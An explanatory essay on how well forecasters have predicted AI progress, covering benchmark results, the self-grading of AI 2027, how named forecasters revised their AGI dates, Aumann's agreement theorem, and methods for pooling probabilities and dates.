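| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

All four results seem to show that the panel expected too little, but some are weaker evidence than they look.

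The FrontierMath scores come from two versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. LEAP's experts had forecast scores on the original problems, where a model could lose points for a correct answer, so some of the jump to 94% may come from the corrections.

The panel's forecasts were too low even on the original problems. Todd's forecast of a 32% score by the end of 2026 was higher than most panelists' forecasts, and AI passed that score a year early.

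The time-horizon question hasn't resolved yet, but AI was already close to the panel's year-end forecasts in May.

The result for work hours is the least clear. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that AI had assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* gives the experts' median forecast for 2025 as 4%, so they expected the share to double. If the midpoint is right, the share rose by only about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. The panel would then have underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth, so the result supports neither side.

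Experts underestimated progress on one coding test, though one result is weak evidence about calibration. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

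AI seemed to have made five years of expected progress almost at once. But a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% was about three problems. (Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The problems change every quarter, which may explain the difference.)

The biggest miss was in mathematics. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gave 7%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

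By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to solve two problems on the list, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast of 10% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.81. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such miss doesn't prove poor calibration. But it fits a pattern of underestimating AI in mathematics, and it supports the view that progress will be fast.

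### Forecasters who already expected AGI soon

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people to arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
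|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

This group was much closer than LEAP's panel on FrontierMath, even though they made their forecasts earlier. That is a point for people with short timelines. But respondents who expected such AI after 2030 were just as accurate as those who expected it sooner. (They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.)

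Forecasters can have long AGI timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, whose long timeline came partly from doubting that benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards AGI.

### How AI 2027 graded itself

*AI 2027* mostly made the opposite mistake, predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. For example, if the scenario allowed 12 months for something that took 16, the pace would be 75%.

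In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, new data had raised that to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

The scenario's early predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The score on SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, far below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

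AI time horizons grew either about as fast as the *AI 2027* team forecast or much more slowly, depending on what counts as the original forecast. They grew at 104% of the pace implied by the team's April 2025 model. But the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error, and time horizons grew at only 66% of the pace it showed. The lower figure is the right one for grading the forecast that readers saw.

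Faster progress may not explain all of the increase since February. In August the team dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. The large miss on SWE-Bench had pulled the average down. They also acknowledged errors that the pace of progress doesn't measure. China hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and AI companies' security was worse than in the scenario. Their biggest error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI, although they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it.

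Falling somewhat behind the scenario's schedule isn't necessarily a forecasting failure, because its dates were closer to the authors' modes than to their medians. If we date the scenario's strong AGI to October 2027, it arrives 30 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, and the middle of that year was 39 months after publication. If AGI arrived then, progress would have run at about 77% of the scenario's pace, which is close to the team's latest estimate.

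A scenario that many people considered extreme has so far been too fast by perhaps a quarter, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. This supports people who expect fast progress, though mostly on the less controversial part of the scenario. Its intelligence explosion happens in 2027, so nobody can grade that part yet. Its authors also chose the measures and graded themselves, although they published the individual predictions for others to check.

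Small changes in the grade also shift the date a lot. Kokotajlo calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

### Company leaders were early

The company leaders were slightly optimistic. According to Todd, when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and that it would take "a year or year and a half". Murphy and colleagues report that the problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, produced a solution 20 months after his forecast, two months later than his upper estimate. Hassabis was still much closer than the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. In June 2025 the president said AI was "very far away" from saying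 anything serious about such problems.

Elon Musk predicted that superhuman AI would arrive in 2025, and it didn't. According to a summary by Murphy and colleagues, AI company leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of those dates haven't passed yet.

Todd's rule is hard to apply to AGI because it could describe either a fixed delay or a multiple of the predicted time. If leaders expect AGI in two years, a delay of up to 12 months means it would take at most three years, while a multiple of up to three means it could take six.

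### Benchmarks, revenue and the economy

Forecasters were underestimating progress on AI benchmarks before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 that had resolved and found no overall bias, but only because forecasters' underestimates of benchmark progress offset their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

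Prieto cautions that some of those other measures had little to do with AI progress. One covered the world's top supercomputers, which scientists mostly used for simulations rather than for training AI.

Predictions about the wider economy have been more accurate than predictions about benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. AI may have had smaller effects. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI. But a Danish study found a similar fall that wasn't strongly linked to whether companies had adopted AI.

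The lack of economic upheaval so far is evidence for longer AGI timelines, but only slight evidence, because most forecasters with short timelines hadn't predicted an upheaval by 2026. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", even though he thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, so that warning can't be fully judged until 2030.

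Some forecasts of small effects are also very hard to prove wrong. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, an increase that would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Revenue is an exception, a real-world measure that almost everyone underestimated. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

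This is evidence against the view that companies will be slow to pay for AI. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace workers, since companies also pay for tools that help their existing staff. Revenue forecasts can also be too high. Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and by October he thought that might have been too optimistic.

### Why many misses can count as one

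Ten missed forecasts with the same cause may be only slightly better evidence than a single miss, just as ten benchmark records from one model are little more informative than one.

OpenAI's o3 model made forecasts on different tests look too low at the same time. With its announcement in December 2024, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, and the best SWE-Bench Verified score rose from 55% to 71.7%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 FrontierMath forecast among people who answered before the announcement.

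Todd also traces many of his own misses to a shared cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which made several of his forecasts too low.

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament show how much this can matter. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their probabilities, about 1 in 500 using the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. The results would then favor the experts' view by 65 to 1.

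At the other extreme, suppose that AI winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025 guaranteed the other three results. Then the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The same results would favor the experts by less than 4 to 1. The truth is probably in between, since all four results depend on better language models but test different skills.

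There is a standard formula for how many independent errors a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of errors and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. Ten errors with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* for AI forecasts, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability.

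### From months to decades

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that someone who is well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. It cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts' dates closely resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had failed.

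The main difficulty is that forecasters can do well in the short term without understanding what will matter later. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that something breaks the current trend in AI progress, such as a shortage of data or a new kind of algorithm. The chance of no break is 86% over three years but only 36% over 20, so someone who always extends the trend may look excellent after three years. It would be hard to tell this forecaster from one who had thought carefully about what might break the trend, yet their forecasts for 2046 could be very different.

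In the tournament, a simple rule of always predicting no change beat the typical participant, but that rule would never predict AGI. Superforecasters may owe some of their success to a milder version of it, the habit of expecting things to stay roughly the same. That habit works well for most political questions but would fail badly if AI were about to automate its own research.

Evidence about longer forecasts is limited. Prieto found that Metaculus was no less accurate on questions that resolved in about two years than on those that resolved in less than one. That is mildly encouraging, but two years is a small part of the time left until 2050. Metaculus also did only slightly better than chance in that tournament, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

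Kokotajlo has a longer record than most. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI development. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote in 2025 that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. Alexander was publishing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo at the time, so he may not have been impartial. Even an impartial judge would have only one essay to go on, and people were more likely to hear about it because it turned out well. Still, four years is much closer to the range of many AGI forecasts than four months is.

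Another forecast from the tournament can be checked by 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favor, but if he doesn't, it will be only about 1.1 to 1 in the superforecasters' favor, which would add very little support for their view.

### How far to adjust

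Someone who keeps making errors in the same direction should correct for it, even if the errors share a cause, because that cause may still be operating. If forecasters underestimate AI because they expect each burst of progress to be the last, they will keep underestimating it until progress slows down.

But applying the size of a benchmark error directly to an AGI date would be a mistake. The median LEAP expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and it did so in roughly a fifth of that time. Dividing the 24 years from 2026 to the panel's AGI date of 2050 by five would move the date to 2031, but this assumes that AI will overcome every remaining obstacle to AGI as quickly as it solved one set of mathematics problems.

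A better approach is to adjust only the parts of a forecast that the record has tested. Suppose an expert forecasts 2050, allowing eight years for AI to master clearly specified office work and 16 more for it to handle messy work reliably and cheaply enough to meet LEAP's definition. If she decides benchmarks have been advancing twice as fast as she assumed, she should halve the eight years but not the 16, which moves her date to 2046. If she thinks the faster pace has only a 50% chance of lasting, she might move it to 2048. She would need evidence about messy work to move it much further.

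People whose timelines depend mainly on benchmarks should adjust more. For example, if an expert had allowed 20 years for the part that depends on benchmarks and four for the rest, halving the first part would move her date from 2050 to 2040.

Whether to move a forecast earlier or later also depends on whose record it is. LEAP's panelists have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, which is a reason to move their dates earlier. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, so there is reason to move its dates later, as Kokotajlo's calculation does. Forecasters who have already changed their method to fix an error would overcorrect if they also adjusted their dates for it. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

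## How forecasters revise and combine views that still differ

Forecasters who have corrected for their past errors will still give different dates, and must then decide how much weight to give each other's forecasts. If Kokotajlo thinks Erdil is about as thoughtful and well informed as he is, Erdil's 10–20% for a software-only explosion is some evidence that Kokotajlo's 50% is too high. A theorem implies that they should end up with the same probability.

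### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone starts with, and a posterior is the probability they reach after seeing their evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

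For example, suppose Gita and Hugo both start with a 50% chance that AI will pass some test by 2030. Each then asks a different adviser whether it will. Gita's adviser is right 80% of the time and says yes, so she moves to 80%. Hugo's is right 90% of the time and says no, so he moves to 10%.

They tell each other only these numbers. Each knows how accurate the other's adviser is, so each can work out what that adviser said. Gita's evidence favors a pass by 4 to 1, and Hugo's counts against it by 9 to 1. If the advisers' errors are independent, the combined odds of a pass are 4 to 9, and both forecasters move to 31%.

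That differs from the 45% midpoint of their forecasts because Hugo had the better adviser. If his adviser had also said yes, Hugo would have announced 90%, and both would have moved to 97%, higher than either's forecast alone.

The general proof starts with a list of every situation consistent with what Gita and Hugo commonly know. Gita's private information divides the list into groups of situations that she can't tell apart. Her posterior must be the same in every group, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. It is therefore also the probability of the event across the whole list. The same reasoning applies to Hugo, although his information divides the list into different groups. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability across the whole list, and both posteriors must equal it.

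Under the same conditions, two people couldn't both expect to profit from a bet with each other. If MacAskill and Moll each expect to gain from their bet on economic growth, and value money in the same way, at least one of the conditions must be false for them.

### Which assumptions fail for AGI

The theorem applies even when some of the evidence is secret. Gita never told Hugo what her adviser said, but he needed only her probability. In principle, outsiders could likewise learn from the forecasts of AI company staff without seeing anything the companies keep secret.

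In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) treat the fact that some researchers at AI companies expect an Automated Coder by 2029 as some evidence for it. They reason that if nobody at the companies expected it, that would be a good reason to doubt it. They don't give these researchers' views much weight, because many other researchers have longer timelines.

The assumption of a common prior fails most clearly. AGI has never happened before, so forecasters have no agreed starting point. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that no existing trend leads directly to a date for full automation. Extrapolating from the share of the economy that AI has automated so far gives a date centuries away, which he also rejected.

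His colleague Tamay Besiroglu suggested counting major new capabilities, such as game playing, language and reasoning. By his count, AI had gained roughly one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought training compute could grow another 1,000 to 10,000 times before computing took up a sizable share of world output. Someone who starts from this count and thinks AI still lacks several capabilities will expect AGI late, even before looking at recent results, though the number of missing capabilities is a matter of judgment.

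Even people who share a model can have different priors. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project compared their forecasts for the Automated Coder and guessed that their biggest difference, apart from the model's explicit inputs, was "pure vibes-level". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while the colleague feels it will take longer.

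Forecasters' current estimates often aren't common knowledge either. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the output of its new model at median settings, which made the revision look much simpler than it was. Some had also attributed the website's default dates, which used Lifland's inputs, to Kokotajlo. Readers who adjusted their own views because of that misattribution were responding to a forecast Kokotajlo hadn't made.

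The proof also assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule, and that each knows the other does. AGI forecasters often suspect each other of bias instead. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought that people who go into AI safety tend to have short timelines already. If he was right, their forecasts partly reflected who had chosen to join the field, so he couldn't reliably infer the evidence behind them.

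### Splitting the difference or holding firm

Philosophers call two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates $43 per person and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past. On the equal-weight view, each should think the two answers are equally likely to be correct.

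The best argument for this is that neither friend has a fair reason to favor their own answer. She can't conclude that he made the mistake just because his answer differs from hers, since that assumes hers is correct. If she could, then after a hundred such disagreements she could decide that she had been right every time and must be much better at arithmetic than he is, without ever having checked a bill.

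The opposing view is that a person may sometimes hold firm. The best argument for this is that evidence supports the same conclusion whether or not people understand it. If one friend added correctly, the numbers on the bill still support $43, and the other friend never had a good reason to believe $45. Giving both views equal weight treats good and bad reasoning alike, and even two people who had both reasoned badly would settle on a midpoint that nothing in the evidence supports. But the advice to hold firm if you reasoned well is hard to follow, because the friend who made the mistake feels as sure as the one who didn't.

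In disputes about AGI, it is usually harder to say who counts as a peer. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about hardware limits as well as dates, so each has reasons to doubt the other's judgment that come from the dispute itself. An onlooker who sets aside everything connected to the dispute can compare little except their past forecasts. Giving both views equal weight is more useful when colleagues disagree about a narrow question.

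In August, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time of coding uplift. This delayed the date he got from Lifland and colleagues' three-input formula by six months. He didn't defer on the final date, and his median was still more than two years earlier than Lifland's.

Because Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland on one input, the doubling time, everyone can see what he conceded and how much it changed his forecast. But deferring also made his forecast less independent, so anyone who averages their dates will count Lifland's opinion about the doubling time twice.

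### How far people move in practice

Participants in the 2022 tournament had incentives to persuade each other and debated for months, but experts and superforecasters barely converged. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, the median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. The institute's later eight-week project on AI risk didn't bring its two groups much closer. Both exercises were mainly about the risks of AI, so they are only indirect evidence about how easily people change their minds about when AGI will arrive.

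LEAP shows how people revise when nobody is organizing a debate. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

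| Group | Average rating, 2025 | Average rating, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. But both groups raised their forecasts, so they may have been reacting to the same news rather than to each other. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled over the same period, from 0.32 to 0.64.

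Individual answers moved more than these averages suggest. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. So about two in five of those who moved more than a point went in the opposite direction to the average. Some of them may have interpreted the year's news differently, but some probably hadn't changed their minds, since people who answer a vague question twice rarely give exactly the same answer.

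The change looks bigger if you count only the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved a whole level, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", although their average moved by only 0.39 of a level.

Many forecasters also change direction together. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Around the same time, Wiblin recorded a video explaining why so many experts had pushed their AGI dates later, but the experts were moving their dates earlier again by the time he published it.

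### The AI Futures authors' dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept an unusually good record of how their forecasts have changed. These are their medians for two milestones, taken from the AI Futures Project's history and its two later updates. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Milestone | When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
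|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

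The table's dates are misleading without the first column, because similar dates can refer to different milestones. Kokotajlo's "mid-2028" of April 2026 is for an easier milestone than his "2028" of April 2025. Between those two forecasts, his AGI date moved about a year later.

In 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts to later dates. Lifland first cites corrections to the team's old forecasting model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, and then early results from the new model. Kokotajlo said in November that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

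In April 2026 they moved their forecasts for both milestones earlier by roughly a year and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons, most of them related to METR's time horizons. Newly tested models had stayed on the faster recent trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that he reduced the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. On a steady exponential trend, models would reach the lower threshold about 1.6 doublings sooner, or a little over six months.

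The smaller shift in August is harder to interpret, because the question changed too. Lifland and colleagues decided to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that they were allowing for deliberate slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be none. Part of the shift may therefore reflect the new condition. In November, METR's report led all of them to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

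The gap between the two men's forecasts hardly closed over the period in the table. For AGI, it was about three years in April 2025 and four a year later. For the Automated Coder, it stayed a little over two years, give or take a few months. The two worked on the same team, used the same model and followed the same news, and their forecasts mostly moved in parallel.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had already moved closer together while they were writing *AI 2027*. When they started drafting it in January 2024, Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. By publication 15 months later, the gap had shrunk from 11 years to three, mostly because Lifland moved his median earlier. He thinks one of his revisions came at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He may have learned from them or just conformed.

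In February 2025, Kokotajlo pushed his AGI forecast back by one year. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who add the time AI needs to master benchmarks to the time it then needs to close the remaining gaps between benchmarks and real work. But he suspected the argument persuaded him only because recent events, such as a slowdown in pretraining, had already changed his intuitions.

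### Erdil's dates

In 2025, Erdil told Patel that he expected a drop-in replacement for remote workers in about 2045, and specified that the replacement had to do "literally everything" that can be done remotely. In November 2026, Patel gave Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, without defining the term.

If full automation means remote work only, Erdil's forecast moved five years earlier. If it also includes physical work, which makes it a harder milestone, his date for remote work alone must have moved by more than five years. The comparison is rough either way, because he never said that 2045 was his median.

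Erdil's views on video games show more clearly how his expectations have changed. In the 2025 interview, he thought AI still seemed very far from being able to pick up an ordinary new game from Steam, an online games store, and play it. Besiroglu said that seeing AI finish a game it had never seen would change his mind substantially. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam next year. He has already taken this into account in his own date, so the date shouldn't move much if AI succeeds and should move more if it fails.

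### Updating too slowly or too fast

A forecaster who uses evidence well can't predict which way her probabilities will move. If she expects to be more confident next year that AGI will arrive by 2035, she should be more confident now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a warning sign. Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. He may have been reacting too cautiously to new evidence, although AI was progressing faster than most people had expected.

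A forecast that drifts later is less suspicious. If a forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, her median always stays the same number of years away, so each year without AGI moves it one year later, even though she has learned nothing surprising. But this can explain at most nine months of Kokotajlo's move of about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

Mowshowitz thought many of the November revisions were "people fixing their failure to update previously", though he also worried that some people were now overreacting. Tadepalli thought people were updating too quickly. Both could be right about different people, because METR's report should have moved someone who had ignored the companies' own claims about their pace more than someone who had already believed them.

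### Turning two probabilities into one

A government that has to make one decision may want a single probability even if its advisers never agree. Combining their forecasts is called pooling, and the simplest method is a plain average. The average of a 20% forecast and a 50% forecast is 35%.

Forecasters can also average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% is odds of 1/4 and 50% is odds of 1. Averaging the logarithms of two forecasts' odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which here gives odds of 1/2, or a probability of 33%.

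The two methods can give very different answers when one forecast is extreme. At the end of the project on AI risk, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The plain average is 10%, but averaging log-odds gives 1.7%. If the skeptics had said 0.012%, the plain average would still be 10%, but the log-odds average would fall to about 0.5%.

Whether a skeptic says one in a thousand or one in ten thousand barely changes the plain average of the forecasts, but it changes the average of their log-odds much more. That sensitivity is useful if the skeptic can tell such small probabilities apart, but it is a weakness if she just wrote down a tiny number. Few people have enough experience with one-in-a-thousand events to be well calibrated about them.

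The methods also handle new evidence differently. If both forecasters see a result with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the event, the 20% forecast rises to 50% and the 50% forecast rises to 80%, so their average probability is 65%. Averaging the original probabilities first and then updating the resulting 35% gives 68%. Averaging log-odds gives 67% whether the forecasters average before or after updating.

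You can make the plain average consistent too by giving more weight to whichever forecaster had thought the result more likely. In this example, that raises the 65% to 68%. This method suits cases where you think one of the two is basically right but don't know which.

Neither method can give an answer outside the range of the forecasts. Gita and Hugo should have gone to 97% if both of their advisers said yes, but any average of 80% and 90% is below 90%. An average is too moderate when forecasters have independent evidence, but it may be about right when they have all read the same reports.

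Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined three methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. They took a weighted average of the methods' probability distributions, with each author choosing their own weights. Averaging can't add confidence when the methods agree, so Kokotajlo added a little by hand. This adjustment is justified only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent.

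### Turning two dates into one

Pooling dates is trickier, because averaging two medians isn't the same as finding the median of the combined forecast. Suppose Iris expects AGI soon and is fairly sure of it, while Jonas expects it late and is very unsure:

| AGI by the end of | Iris | Jonas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2031 | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| 2033 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
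| 2039 | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| 2049 | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |

Iris's median is 2029 and Jonas's is 2049, which average to 2039. But their combined forecast reaches 50% in 2033. Iris puts nearly all her probability in a few early years, while Jonas spreads his over decades, so her forecast has more influence on the combined median. If Jonas were confident and Iris unsure, the combined median would be later than 2039.

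Averaging forecasters' medians and taking the median of their combined distribution can give similar dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for the Automated Coder average to December 2028. The combined median is about November 2028 if we draw straight lines between their published percentiles, though it would probably be somewhat earlier with more realistic curves.

Survey organizers often take the median of everyone's medians, which is how LEAP got its date of 2050. A few extreme answers can't move this median much, but it doesn't show how far apart the panelists are.

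### What one consensus date leaves out

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. The variance of a pooled forecast is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so if these two parts are equal, the pooled forecast is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical person's own forecast.

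The Forecasting Research Institute gives 2039 and 2065 as the LEAP experts' 25% and 75% dates for AGI. These are median answers, so they show how unsure a typical expert is and leave out most of the disagreement among experts. If the half-and-half split holds for this question too, pooling the experts' forecasts would widen the range to roughly 2034 to 2071.

The summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits that a typical expert sees a substantial chance of AGI coming more than a decade earlier, and that many experts have a median far from 2050. Even if a perfect debate brought all of them to the same forecast, it might remove only half of the variance.

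The share of total uncertainty that comes from disagreement between forecasters varies by question. When Karger and colleagues asked economists about growth in 2030, disagreement made up only about a sixth of it. A single consensus forecast leaves out less when disagreement is this small, as long as it includes the economists' own uncertainty.

### Giving some forecasters more weight

An obvious way to improve on equal weights is to give more weight to people with better records. Company leaders would get the most weight under Todd's scores for the past 18 months, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters. That is nearly the reverse of the order one might have chosen in 2022, when superforecasters had the best record on other subjects.

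Moderately unequal weights often change a combined forecast less than people expect. Giving the person at 50% three times as much weight as the person at 20% raises the average from 35% to 42.5%. Only very unequal weights bring the average close to one person's forecast, and justifying them takes a lot of independent evidence.

Forecasters can set the weights with Bayes' rule, multiplying each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what then happened. This can easily go wrong, as the four AI results from the 2022 tournament show. They favor the experts by anywhere from less than 4 to 1 up to 65 to 1, depending on how independent the results were. If the experts gave an event a 50% chance and the other group gave it 20%, the pooled probability would be about 44% with weights of 4 to 1 and 49.5% with weights of 65 to 1.

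If a forecast can be divided into parts, it makes sense to weight forecasters unequally only on the parts where they have a track record. For AGI dates as a whole, equal weights with a modest adjustment for track record are easier to defend than weights that differ sharply.

### When to keep two scenarios

A pooled probability is useful when a decision depends on the overall chance of an event, such as whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile if the chance is above 15%. A pooled date is less useful when the forecasters expect different futures. The combined median for Iris and Jonas is 2033, but Iris thinks AGI will probably have arrived by then, and Jonas thinks it will probably still be well over a decade away. A project that will be ready in 2033 is too late if Iris is right and could have taken much longer if Jonas is right.

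Keeping the two forecasts separate also makes it easier to learn from what happens. Suppose 2031 ends without AGI. Iris gave that a 20% chance and Jonas gave it 95%, so if the two forecasts started with equal weights, the weight on Iris's forecast should fall from 50% to about 17%. The combined median then moves from 2033 to about 2047. This 14-year delay would seem strange to someone who had seen only the combined median, since 2033 had not yet arrived. The separate forecasts explain it, because Iris had put most of the probability on dates that have now passed.
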